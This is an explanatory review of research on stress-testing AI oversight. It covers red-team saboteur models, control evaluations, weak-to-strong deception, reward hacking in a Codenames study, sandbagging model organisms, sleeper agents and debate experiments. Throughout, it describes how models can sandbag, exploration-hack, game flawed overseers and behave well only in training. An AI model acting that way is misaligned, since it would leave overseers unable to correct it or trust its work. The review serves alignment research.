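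Suppose ordinary training produces research advice that the overseer scores at 80 and experts score at 75. With *α* at 0.8, the reward is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 75, or 49. Bad advice that experts score at 30 would earn 57.2 if the overseer still gave it 79. If the overseer noticed the problem and gave it 50, it would earn only 34. Training favors the bad advice only if the overseer scores it above about 69.

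The red team repeats this with different weights and looks for the worst model that the overseer would not reject. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggested that a saboteur should count as not rejected if its average reward from the overseer is above the tenth percentile of what normally trained models get, and none of its actions score much worse than anything seen in normal training. If a model can meet both conditions while scoring very badly on the true measure, the oversight is not locally adequate.

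A sandwiching experiment measures how good a model becomes under a weak overseer, while the red-team test measures how much bad behavior the overseer could miss. Shlegeris and Greenblatt wanted developers to use both. A new training technique might make models more honest without making the overseer better at catching dishonesty, and only sandwiching would detect that improvement.

### Giving the checker more information than the overseer

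Researchers still need a source for the true score. The simplest option is to check some of the work more carefully than is practical during training, as with the long inspections in the 2016 example. If nobody can do that for the task in question, researchers can choose a similar task on which somebody has better information and withhold that information from the overseer.

For example, suppose developers want a model to predict how a political crisis will develop over the next two months. They can pick a similar past crisis and show the overseer only what people knew at the time. The checker knows what happened next, so it can identify forecasts that seemed sensible to the overseer but were badly wrong.

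As another example, suppose mathematicians in a new subfield want research advice from a model but worry that they couldn't tell if the advice was deliberately bad. Researchers could run the test in number theory instead, with overseers who know about as much number theory as the mathematicians know about their subfield. The red team would try to train a model whose advice satisfies the overseers but not the experienced number theorists who check the results.

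This differs from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which the overseers knew much less than the people a developer would employ. *Protocol evaluations*, a later essay based on ideas from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, points out that nobody knows how weak such stand-ins should be. It recommends keeping the overseers' expertise realistic and changing the subject instead. In its example, developers who want help with AI safety research remove string theory from a model's training data and train the model to do string theory research. The model's supervisors know as much about string theory as the best safety researchers know about safety, which the essay says is not much. The developers then use the withheld material to judge whether the model was helpful.

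Tests that depend on specialists will become harder to run as models surpass those specialists. Forecasting is less vulnerable because the outcome of a past event remains a valid check however capable the model is.

Researchers can also test an overseer on questions whose right answer nobody knows, by training two copies of a model to give contradictory answers that the overseer accepts. If the copies succeed, the overseer has accepted at least one wrong answer. Failure wouldn't show that the overseer is reliable, because an overseer that accepted only the same false answer every time would also prevent contradictions.

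### Separate tests for honest and scheming models

Later in 2023, Ansh turned these ideas into a two-part scheme, with help from Shlegeris, Greenblatt and their colleague Fabien Roger. In the first part, researchers assume that even the most capable model is not scheming and run ordinary sandwiching experiments.

The second part assumes that the model is scheming in whatever way would most damage the method under test. The red team supplies copies of the model that try to undermine the method. A *blue team*, the researchers defending the method, must show that it still performs well when they use those copies.

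Assuming that a model is hostile makes the problem easier to study. Researchers cannot predict well whether training will produce a scheming model, because that depends on how training generalizes. In *AI Control*, Shlegeris explains that developers who assume hostility only need to know what the model is capable of. This is much easier to find out, because they can train it directly on a task and see how well it does.

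*Protocol evaluations* suggests combining the two results with an estimate *p* of the chance that models are scheming:

expected value = *p* × value if scheming + (1 − *p*) × value if not scheming

Suppose one oversight method is worth 90 with honest models but only 20 with scheming ones, while a more cautious method is worth 75 and 60. If the probability *p* that a model is scheming is 10%, the first method has the higher expected value, at 83 to 73.5. If *p* is 50%, the second method does, at 67.5 to 55. The two are equal when *p* is about 27%.

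The estimate of *p* is a rough guess. Greenblatt recalled in 2026 that in 2024 he would have put it at about 2% for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if their basic design didn't change. Such a low figure would favor the first method in this example, but only because the worst outcome is worth 20. If a scheming model could cause a catastrophe, a 2% chance might outweigh everything else. *Protocol evaluations* therefore suggests that considering the three quantities separately may be better than calculating a single total.

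*How do we more safely defer to AIs*, written in 2026 about handing safety research over to AI systems, makes a similar division. It requires both that the systems are not scheming and that they are aligned and competent at work that is confusing and hard to check. A model could meet either condition without the other.

### Methods for which the red-team test is unfair

Ansh thought the second part of his scheme was probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. Some of these methods look for signs of what a model knows in its internals, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The red team can challenge such a method only if it is allowed to shape those internals, but Ansh thought a real scheming model probably could not shape its own. The method could therefore fail the test and still work against any scheming model developers are likely to meet.

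*Protocol evaluations* describes two forms of red-team test. In a *malign initialization*, the red team supplies a misbehaving model and the blue team applies its whole method, including any training. In a *control evaluation*, the blue team may not change the model it receives. If the method involves training, the blue team first trains the real model and records how well it fits the training examples. The red team must then supply a model that fits them equally well.

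| | Ordinary sandwiching | Malign initialization | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the model | Not scheming | Scheming | Scheming |
| Can the blue team train it? | Yes | Yes | No, it must fit the training examples as it is |
| Can it test methods that read internals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | A scheming model can behave well during the test | Training may affect a real schemer differently | Ignores how training generalizes |

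With malign initializations, the blue team could pass the test using a method that would not work on a model that learned to scheme during the developers' own training. In the extreme case, the blue team could erase the red team's model and train a new one from scratch, exactly as the developers trained the original. This would remove all the bad behavior the red team had put in, but if the developers' original training had produced a scheming model, repeating it would not help. A milder method that partly disrupts the model might pass the test for the same reason.

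Control evaluations avoid this, but they run into Ansh's other reservation. They are based on the assumption that researchers will learn little about how training generalizes before they have to decide whether a model is safe. Ansh called this "fairly antithetical" to weak-to-strong research. If the red team replaces the student with its own model, the result no longer depends on what the student learned. Another researcher has made the same objection to using control evaluations on scalable oversight in general. Oversight during training is supposed to produce a trustworthy model, so replacing that model with a hostile one discards whatever the oversight achieved.

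This objection seems right, and it applies more to failed tests than to passed ones. If a method passes a test against a hostile model, its developers have strong evidence that it doesn't depend on the model's good intentions. If it fails, they know that the overseer couldn't stop a saboteur, but not whether their training would produce one. Ansh found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, though he didn't think this was reason enough to reject them.

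### Models that recognize what people can check

Ansh's third reservation was about the first part of his proposal, which was to run sandwiching experiments on the models developers plan to deploy, in subjects that people can check and that resemble the ones they can't. He acknowledged that a model could probably tell the two kinds of subject apart. A scheming model might then do good work in cryptography, where experts would notice bad work, but do bad work in safety research, where they might not notice it.

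Choosing a more similar subject doesn't solve this, because the model only has to recognize that people already know a lot about it. *Protocol evaluations* therefore treats even a very close analogy as a measure of how well a method works when the model is not scheming. An analogy can also miss rare disasters. If a model takes one catastrophic action during its entire deployment, researchers might have to run the test for longer than the deployment to see one. They can shorten the test by focusing on situations where the model could do serious harm.

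The red-team test depends less on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt made no attempt to hide the test. Training rewards the copy for misbehaving during the test, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have chosen to behave well. But the test still relies on training to bring out the model's full ability. A scheming model might *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability, and the red team would then miss a weakness that the model could exploit later.

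One way this could happen is *exploration hacking*, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt described in 2023 as a theoretical possibility that nobody had observed. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines it as an agent strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Training can reinforce only the actions an agent tries. An agent might avoid the rewarded behavior completely, so that its reward never rises and training appears to have failed. Or it might improve a little and then settle for less than it could achieve.

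In most training, a reward that never rises is a sign that something is wrong. In the red-team test, good oversight would also keep the reward from rising, because the model would have no way to do bad work and still win approval. Researchers would therefore need other evidence that the model had really tried to defeat the oversight.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought this was manageable. They expected models to become dangerous and useful before becoming able to resist training in ways nobody could fix. The main exception was behavior that earns a reward so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce. They also noted that researchers sometimes only need to estimate how well a model would do if it tried, for example by extrapolating from the results of other models. This would bring back some of the extrapolation the test was designed to avoid.

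### What was missing and what later work added

Shlegeris later wrote that he was sad nobody had really developed the arguments further. He considered the subject very important, but there was still little empirical research on it. He gave one example of relevant work, a paper on password-locked models, in which researchers hide an ability in a model and test whether training can recover it.

The original proposal also left a theoretical problem unsolved. In debate, amplification and similar methods, the AI models that help the overseer might collude with the model they are supposed to assess. The red team therefore has to attack the whole system at once, with a set of models that all appear to perform well. Shlegeris and Greenblatt found a counterexample to every formal rule they devised for such a test. They considered the counterexamples fairly unrealistic and thought common sense might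 be enough to decide whether a red team had found a real failure.

In 2025, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tested a version of the combined reward on a simplified form of Codenames, a word game. A small language model gave clues to help a partner guess as many good words as possible before hitting a bad one. The overseer was a short program that estimated the partner's score but ignored two of the four bad words. After ordinary training, the overseer estimated an average score of 4.22, while the true score was 2.78. When training also penalized true success, the overseer's estimate fell only slightly, to 4.00, but the true score fell to 1.73.

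The experiment also tested a second model that pointed out bad words the partner might guess, so the overseer no longer had to look for them. With this help, the penalty reduced the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. This shows that the test can distinguish a weak oversight process from a stronger one in a case where researchers designed the overseer's flaw themselves and knew which kind of help would correct it. A reader pointed out that the experiment was better suited to finding opportunities for reward hacking than to detecting deliberate sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging would require a slightly different reward, one that minimizes the true score while keeping the overseer's score above a fixed minimum.

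Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that the field lacked a systematic way to compare oversight methods and proposed scoring each method by how strongly it favors telling the truth over deception. Engels and colleagues objected that most guarantees about using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones in stages had been qualitative. Civil aviation, by contrast, has numerical safety standards. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the empirical study of scalable oversight methods among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

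The closest match to the 2023 proposal is *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, June 2026), which presents its framework as a form of the evaluation that Shlegeris and Greenblatt described and applies it to proposals for machine learning experiments. The researchers found that a strong model could satisfy a weaker grader with proposals that a better-informed grader rated as poor. Giving the weaker grader better instructions made it much harder to fool, but the researchers needed the better-informed grader to find those instructions, and developers may not have one in practice. The researchers instructed the model to misbehave rather than training it to, and they left debate and other forms of assistance for the grader to future work.

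## Evidence from strong models given a reason to mislead

Three experiments have given a strong model something to gain from its weak supervisor's mistakes. When a second training goal conflicted with the supervisor's, strong models stopped giving correct answers to many questions the supervisor could not judge. In a word game, a model learned to exploit a flawed overseer unless the oversight method did the part of the job that the overseer did badly. In the most recent experiment, weak supervisors could get full effort from models trained to underperform, but only if the models couldn't tell training from deployment. The researchers supplied the reason to mislead in each case, so the results are better evidence of how overseers perform under pressure than of whether models would scheme on their own.

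### When a second goal competes with the supervisor's

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a weak model teach a strong one to prefer harmless responses while a second training signal rewarded the strong model for pursuing a conflicting goal. Developers face such conflicts because they want assistants to be both helpful and harmless, and a refusal can avoid harm but be unhelpful. Training on both goals usually makes a model somewhat less harmless. Yang and colleagues asked whether this loss would occur where the supervisor could notice it.

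They began with reward modeling. Each example contained a request and two responses, and the model had to say how confident it was that the less harmful response was better. The supervisors were GPT-2 models of four sizes. The students were larger GPT-2 models and two of Meta's OPT models, the bigger of which has 6.7 billion parameters. Each supervisor learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 4,000 for the student. The students trained under three conditions:

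- *No conflict.* The student learned only from the weak labels.
- *Explicit conflict.* Whenever the student's confidence in the harmless response fell below 50%, an extra term in the loss pushed it further toward the harmful one.
- *Implicit conflict.* The student also learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples of which response was more helpful.

To decide what a model knows, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of it on correct labels. A test question counted as known if this copy had at least 75% confidence in the right answer. They then took the questions that the no-conflict student got right and a student trained with a conflict got wrong. The *deception score* is the share of these lost answers that fall on questions the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't:

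deception score = lost answers that only the strong model knows ÷ all lost answers

If the conflict makes a student lose 200 correct answers and 80 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.4. A student that loses 8 out of 20 gets the same score, so the measure doesn't show how much harm the conflict did. Yang and colleagues argue that a student should give up these answers last, because they are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and the supervisor can't notice their loss. They treat any score above zero as *weak-to-strong deception*, meaning the student behaves well on what the supervisor knows and badly on what it doesn't.

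In reward modeling, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger.

The pattern was similar in preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The student received only the supervisor's choice between the two responses, not its confidence. Additional tests with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters gave the same overall result. However, in the main preference experiments, students taught by the two smallest GPT-2 models were less accurate than their supervisors, so they had not gained much from weak-to-strong training. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

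They tried several remedies. Training the student only on labels that were correct and confident did not reduce the deception score, and giving uncertain labels less weight had little effect. Bootstrapping, which adds an intermediate model, worked better. With Mistral 7B as the final student, it consistently lowered the score. Accuracy also improved, but much of the problem remained.

### Deception or weaker labels

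Yang and colleagues suggest that strong students can detect what their supervisors don't know and make their sacrifices in those areas. A simpler explanation is that a supervisor's labels influence the student less where the supervisor is unsure.

In the explicit conflict, this follows from the loss itself. Suppose the supervisor's confidence in the correct response is *w* and the student's is below 50%. The extra term has a weight *α*. For that one example, the combined loss is smallest when the student's confidence is

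*w* ÷ (1 + *α*)

In the main experiments, *α* was 0.5. If the supervisor is 60% confident, training draws the student toward 40%, so it stays on the wrong side of 50%. If the supervisor is 90% confident, training draws the student toward 60%. Once the student passes 50%, the extra term switches off and the student can go on to 90%. The dividing line is a supervisor confidence of 75%, which is also the cutoff for what the supervisor "knows". The extra term can therefore hold a student to a wrong answer only on examples the supervisor doesn't "know" by this definition, and the student doesn't have to recognize anything about its supervisor for this to happen.

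The calculation doesn't predict the deception scores exactly, because it treats each training example separately and the scores come from other questions. The pattern also held when Yang and colleagues moved the cutoff to 70%, 80% or 85%. But the underlying reason doesn't depend on an exact cutoff, and it probably applies to the implicit conflict too. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are close to 50/50 or often wrong, so they counteract the helpfulness examples less. This could also explain why removing uncertain labels didn't help, since the student then gets hardly any harmlessness training on the questions its supervisor can't judge.

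Yang and colleagues recognized that the deception score might rise with the student's ability simply because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score rose faster than the share of test questions that only the student knew. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

That conclusion doesn't follow if most of the lost answers come from questions the supervisor doesn't know. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know half the test questions, and the student goes from knowing 40% of that half to knowing 60%. The share of the test that only the student knows then rises ten points, from 20% to 30%. If the lost answers are spread evenly over the half the supervisor doesn't know, the deception score rises twenty points, from 0.4 to 0.6.

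One published example, a request about stealing electricity, also fits the simpler explanation. The weak supervisor had 43% confidence in the harmless response, and the strong model trained on correct labels had 99%. The student trained on weak labels had only 53%, so it barely favored the harmless response before the conflict. Adding the helpfulness examples lowered its confidence to 30%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged a similar ambiguity when they compared students trained on weak labels alone with students trained on correct ones. Stronger students again made more of their mistakes on questions that only they knew, but they might have copied these mistakes from the labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the phenomenon as strong models overfitting to noisy labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tries to separate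 the two causes. Its main measure, "blind-spot deception", counts a student's confident errors where the supervisor is uncertain. This excludes many copied mistakes, but a student can be confidently wrong in these cases without taking advantage of the supervisor. A broader measure also includes cases where the supervisor was confidently wrong and the student may have inherited the error.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues therefore involve honest error and a competing reward, but show no sign of scheming. They also lack the full pressure of reinforcement learning, since the labels are fixed. Whatever the cause, the result matters for oversight because a supervisor that checks a student only on questions the supervisor understands will overestimate how well the student behaves.

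Weak-to-strong deception also matters for methods that rely on the student's own judgment, as the confidence loss does. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify whether it needs a weak label. The paper lists this deception among its limitations because the classifier that makes the decision might not be reliable enough for future systems.

### A word game with flawed overseers

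*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gave the model an incentive to mislead its overseer, which training on fixed labels does not provide. It used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to write clues in a simplified game of Codenames, with rewards based on an overseer's judgment of each new clue.

Each game had six good words and four bad ones. The guesser was a program that picked words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. An overseer could calculate the true score exactly by finding the bad word most similar to the clue and counting the good words that were more similar still. The researchers then built three flawed versions of this overseer:

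- A *lazy* overseer skipped two of the good words, so it sometimes gave a clue too low a score.
- A *negligent* overseer skipped two of the bad words, so it sometimes gave too high a score.
- A *biased* overseer looked at every word but halved the similarity of two bad ones, which also led to scores that were too high.

They also gave the overseer two kinds of help. In *consultancy*, the model listed the good words it was aiming for, and the overseer only had to decide whether the guesser would pick all of them. This makes up for laziness, because the overseer no longer has to go through the good words. With *critiques*, a second model pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick too early, and the overseer judged whether any objection was right. This makes up for both laziness and negligence. Neither method corrects bias, because the overseer still compares the words itself.

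Some runs added an incentive to fool the overseer. The model earned more for a clue if the flawed overseer rated it higher than an unflawed one would. The incentive had no effect when the two agreed. The table shows the average true score over 4,096 games, without the incentive and with it at a strength of 0.75.

| Overseer's flaw | Overseer scores the clue alone | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
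| None | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

When a method corrects a flaw, the code guarantees the same result as with a perfect overseer, because the overseer never performs the step it would get wrong. The results for flaws that a method doesn't correct are more informative. With a biased overseer, the incentive lowered the true score by 1.23 when the overseer worked alone, but by only 0.38 with consultancy and 0.20 with critiques. Both methods therefore seemed to give some protection even against a flaw they weren't designed for.

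A simple search program cast doubt on that protection. It sampled eight possible clues and chose the one with the highest reward, counting the incentive. With a biased overseer, its true score fell to between 1.13 and 1.16 under all three arrangements. Clues that would fool a biased overseer still existed even when the overseer had help, but the language model had not learned to find them. The researchers thought longer training might have produced larger effects. Any red-team test could be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

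The problem was hard to detect from the overseer's scores. In another run, the overseer worked alone and skipped only one bad word, and the incentive was half as strong as usual. The true score fell by about 0.65, while the overseer's score fell by only about 0.05. Even without an incentive to cheat, the true score tended to level off during training while a flawed overseer's score kept rising.

Help did reduce the overseer's work. An unflawed overseer made about nine word comparisons per clue alone, 4.5 with consultancy and 2.3 with critiques. But both methods used twice as many training steps, and each step with critiques took roughly twice as much computation as one with consultancy. In terms of the 2016 problem, the methods replaced some of the overseer's time with computation.

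The game probably makes critiques look better than they would elsewhere. A reader of the study pointed out that the best possible objection names the same bad word that determines the true score, so an objection can't be too persuasive. In an ordinary argument, a critic can raise a convincing objection to a correct answer. The author replied that the biased overseer partly covers this case.

The Codenames study includes systematic error and strong pressure on the overseer but no scheming, since the incentive to fool the overseer came from the reward the researchers wrote.

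### Getting full effort from models trained to underperform

A model can also exploit a weak supervisor by sandbagging, which means doing work that looks acceptable but falls short of its ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether training can bring out such a model's best work when nobody can check that work reliably. The researchers made model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a bad behavior so that it can be studied, by training capable models to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to recover the models' true performance using only weaker models as supervisors.

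In supervised fine-tuning, the sandbagging model learned to imitate a weaker model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, it earned reward under weak supervision.

When the supervisor was only moderately weaker than the model, fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions restored nearly all of the model's performance. The supervisor wasn't sandbagging, so imitating its solutions trained the model to stop sandbagging too. The model could then do better than the examples it was trained on, as students do in ordinary weak-to-strong training. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning alone did not restore full performance.

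Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking. One likely reason is that a sandbagging model makes too few real attempts for training to reinforce. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, one is a real attempt and 50 are wrong but look right to the supervisor. Training would reward convincing wrong answers about 50 times as often as real attempts. If fine-tuning first gets the model to make a real attempt at most problems, most rewarded answers are likely to be real solutions, and further training makes them more common.

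Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably, even with a much weaker supervisor. Fine-tuning stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of imperfect supervision taught one model to cheat and another to do better work, which suggests that its effect depends on how the model behaves when training begins.

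The result held only when the model could not distinguish training from deployment. A model that could tell them apart could perform well throughout training and sandbag again afterwards. The researchers could detect this because they chose tasks with known answers. Developers who rely on weak supervision because they can't check the work might see good results in training and miss the decline in deployment.

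This condition may be hard to meet in practice. Work in deployment can last longer, involve real users and have real consequences, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that current models can already notice such differences. The condition matters less in a red-team test, where the model only needs to do its best during training.

In the sandbagging study, the weak supervisors make honest errors and reinforcement learning applies real pressure. The study also comes closer to scheming than the other two experiments, because some of its models behave well in training and badly later. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes an AI that games its training to gain power later from one that eventually takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. A sandbagging model organism fits neither description. Its behavior resembles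 that of the first kind, but researchers trained the behavior into it, and it doesn't need its own goal to carry it out.

### How well model organisms represent real schemers

The main doubt about the sandbagging result is whether misbehavior that researchers train into a model is as hard to remove as misbehavior that arises on its own. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that model organisms may be "shallow" and points out that their bad behavior can be very easy to remove. For example, researchers have recovered the abilities of password-locked models by having them memorize a few weak answers. In related experiments, training an underperforming model many times on as few as two poor examples often made it much more capable.

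The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *sleeper agents*, which are models trained to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior, especially in its largest models. Researchers who later repeated the experiment with Llama models got mixed results. Unrelated training to talk like a pirate stopped the hidden behavior in every 70-billion-parameter version. When they trained one of these models to speak normally again, the behavior returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. One 8-billion-parameter version kept the behavior despite all their attempts to remove it.

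These results affect how much the sandbagging study can show. The supervised fine-tuning step stopped the sandbagging, but fine-tuning on unrelated material can sometimes do the same to a model organism. A successful result therefore needs to be compared with the effect of unrelated training. If training a model to talk like a pirate restores its performance just as well, the weak supervisor's solutions contributed little to the recovery.

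Not all model organisms are this fragile. In tests of 15 bad behaviors, models that misbehaved only because of a standing instruction in their prompt lost the behavior very easily. When researchers had instead installed the behavior by adjusting all of a model's parameters, pirate training reduced it by only about 25% on average before it lowered the model's mathematics score by a tenth.

Making a model organism easy to measure can make it less realistic. Researchers often train a model to sandbag unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets them confirm that the model still has its full ability, which the experiment requires. But this training also gives the model continued practice at doing the task well. In tests on difficult mathematics problems, password locking made it easier to restore the model's performance.

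The way researchers install a behavior matters for other methods too. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues examined whether common training methods make hidden behavior unrealistically easy to find in a model's internals, and concluded that this depends heavily on the training method. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many model organisms still do well on MMLU but become noticeably worse at following instructions. Developers would be unlikely to deploy a model with such obvious damage, so these model organisms are poor stand-ins for a scheming model that has gone unnoticed.

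The reasons a model has learned to give itself may also affect how it responds to training. Anthropic trained eight model organisms on written reasoning about why they should act differently during training, then gave them 30 steps of reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to reason explicitly about what they would do without monitoring kept more of the difference between their behavior during training and their behavior otherwise. Two models that misbehave at the same rate can therefore respond quite differently to the same training.

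Failures on model organisms are therefore more informative than successes. If an oversight method can't correct a behavior that researchers installed with brief training, it would probably struggle with a more deeply ingrained one. If it succeeds, the behavior may have been easy to remove. In the sandbagging study, the more secure findings are that reinforcement learning alone usually fails and that a model that recognizes training can return to sandbagging. The success of the combined method is weaker evidence about a real schemer.

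A real schemer might not be harder to correct, though. Its behavior might be more closely tied to the rest of what it learned, but might also be less consistent than that of a model trained to misbehave at every suitable opportunity.

Redwood Research proposes using behaviors already deeply ingrained in ordinary models to study whether developers could train away scheming by correcting the few instances they catch. One project would take a model that sometimes hacks its rewards, train it against a small number of known cases, and measure whether it hacks less in other situations. Researchers would vary the number of cases to see how many the training needs. If the model learns to avoid only the cases it was caught in, there is less reason to expect this approach to work on scheming.

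The other project uses the refusals that models learn in safety training. A model that refuses a harmful request may know the answer and withhold it, much as a sandbagging model withholds its best work. Researchers would try to get correct answers without training the model on any, for example by training it to say that it intends to comply or by rewarding answers that another model judges useful.

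Reward hacking is a better test of behavior that arose by itself, because developers don't set out to teach it. They teach refusals deliberately, though with far more training than most model organisms receive. Both projects would show how well training can remove an ingrained behavior, but neither requires a model that has long-term goals to protect.

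## Evidence from debates judged by weaker models

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, so at least one must defend a false answer. Researchers can therefore test oversight against a model arguing for something false without first training one to misbehave. Experiments since 2023 have found that debate helps a judge considerably when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. When the judge has the same information but is less capable than the debaters, the benefit is smaller and depends on the models. None of these experiments tested debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge.

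### How debate and consultancy work

A debate starts with a question and two possible answers, one of which is correct. The researchers assign one answer to each of two copies of a model. Each copy writes an opening argument, reads what the other has written, and replies, usually for about three rounds. A weaker judge reads the transcript and picks an answer, and the researchers check whether it is correct.

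Suppose the question is whether a captain in a story left his ship willingly. One debater says he did and quotes his cheerful farewell to the crew. The other quotes the next line, in which a guard is pointing a gun at the captain. The judge now has the evidence that the first debater left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write that debate assumes it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

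Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than guessing. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and training teaches the model to sound right.

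Bowman and colleagues recommended debate for sandwiching experiments because it pushes even a normally helpful model to present the best evidence for a wrong answer. This exposes the people supervising the model to skilled misbehavior, which was missing from the group's own 2022 experiment with a helpful assistant. They added that instructing a model to debate only approximates the full method, which trains the model with rewards that set the two sides against each other.

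### When the judge cannot read the story

The first successful experiments used the QuALITY stories from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, but judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. These skilled people stood in for future AI systems, though the team also tried GPT-4 as the debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models for all the debaters and compared human judges with model judges.

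| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The model judge in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between answering from the question alone and reading the story.

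Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when the debaters were GPT-4. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful evidence, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues improved their debaters' performance by having each one write 16 versions of an argument. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, then chose the version most likely to convince a judge.

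Choosing arguments this way puts mild pressure on the overseer, because it favors convincing arguments whether or not they are true. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, as critics of sandwiching would expect, because the selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. In debate, judges became more accurate, because the selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent.

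This is the best evidence that having an opponent can make optimization pressure help the judge. However, picking the best of 16 arguments is much weaker optimization than training, which can make a model very good at a trick it would rarely have tried before. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed dishonest strategies that only stronger optimization would reveal.

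Michael and colleagues also scored the judges on how sure they were of the correct answer:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50/50 straight away scores −1. One who is 95% sure and right scores about −0.07, but one who is 95% sure and wrong scores about −4.3. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions they averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have scored higher by declaring 50/50 at the start, even though they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time.

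When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, so they still made confident errors, as judges had in 2022. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were more cautious. Discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

### When the judge sees everything but is less able

When the judge cannot see the story, it lacks information that the debaters have. It could answer the question after reading the right page, and the debaters compete to show it that page. A less capable judge may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Oversight of very capable systems will probably involve gaps in both information and ability, but more quotations won't help a judge who cannot follow the reasoning.

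Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the data from Khan and colleagues suggest that judges did better with the checked quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotation checker rather than the arguments. Khan and colleagues warned that without the checker, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

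Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and four models took turns as judge. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw the same text as the debaters. The last task used questions with images.

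Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Kenton and colleagues didn't consider this a strong result, because consultancy is a weak baseline when half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer. They thought a better test was whether the judge did better with a debate than when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same text as the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
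| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The middle two judges are the most relevant to oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had no disadvantage on the tasks in the last column. GPT-3.5's gain on those tasks is weak evidence, because a gain that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time and there are several comparisons. Even on the hidden articles, every judge did better when it read the article than when it read a debate about it.

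Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 debates on logic problems in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not recognize that it was right. A quotation might have settled a debate about a story, but in these debates the judge had to be able to check the reasoning.

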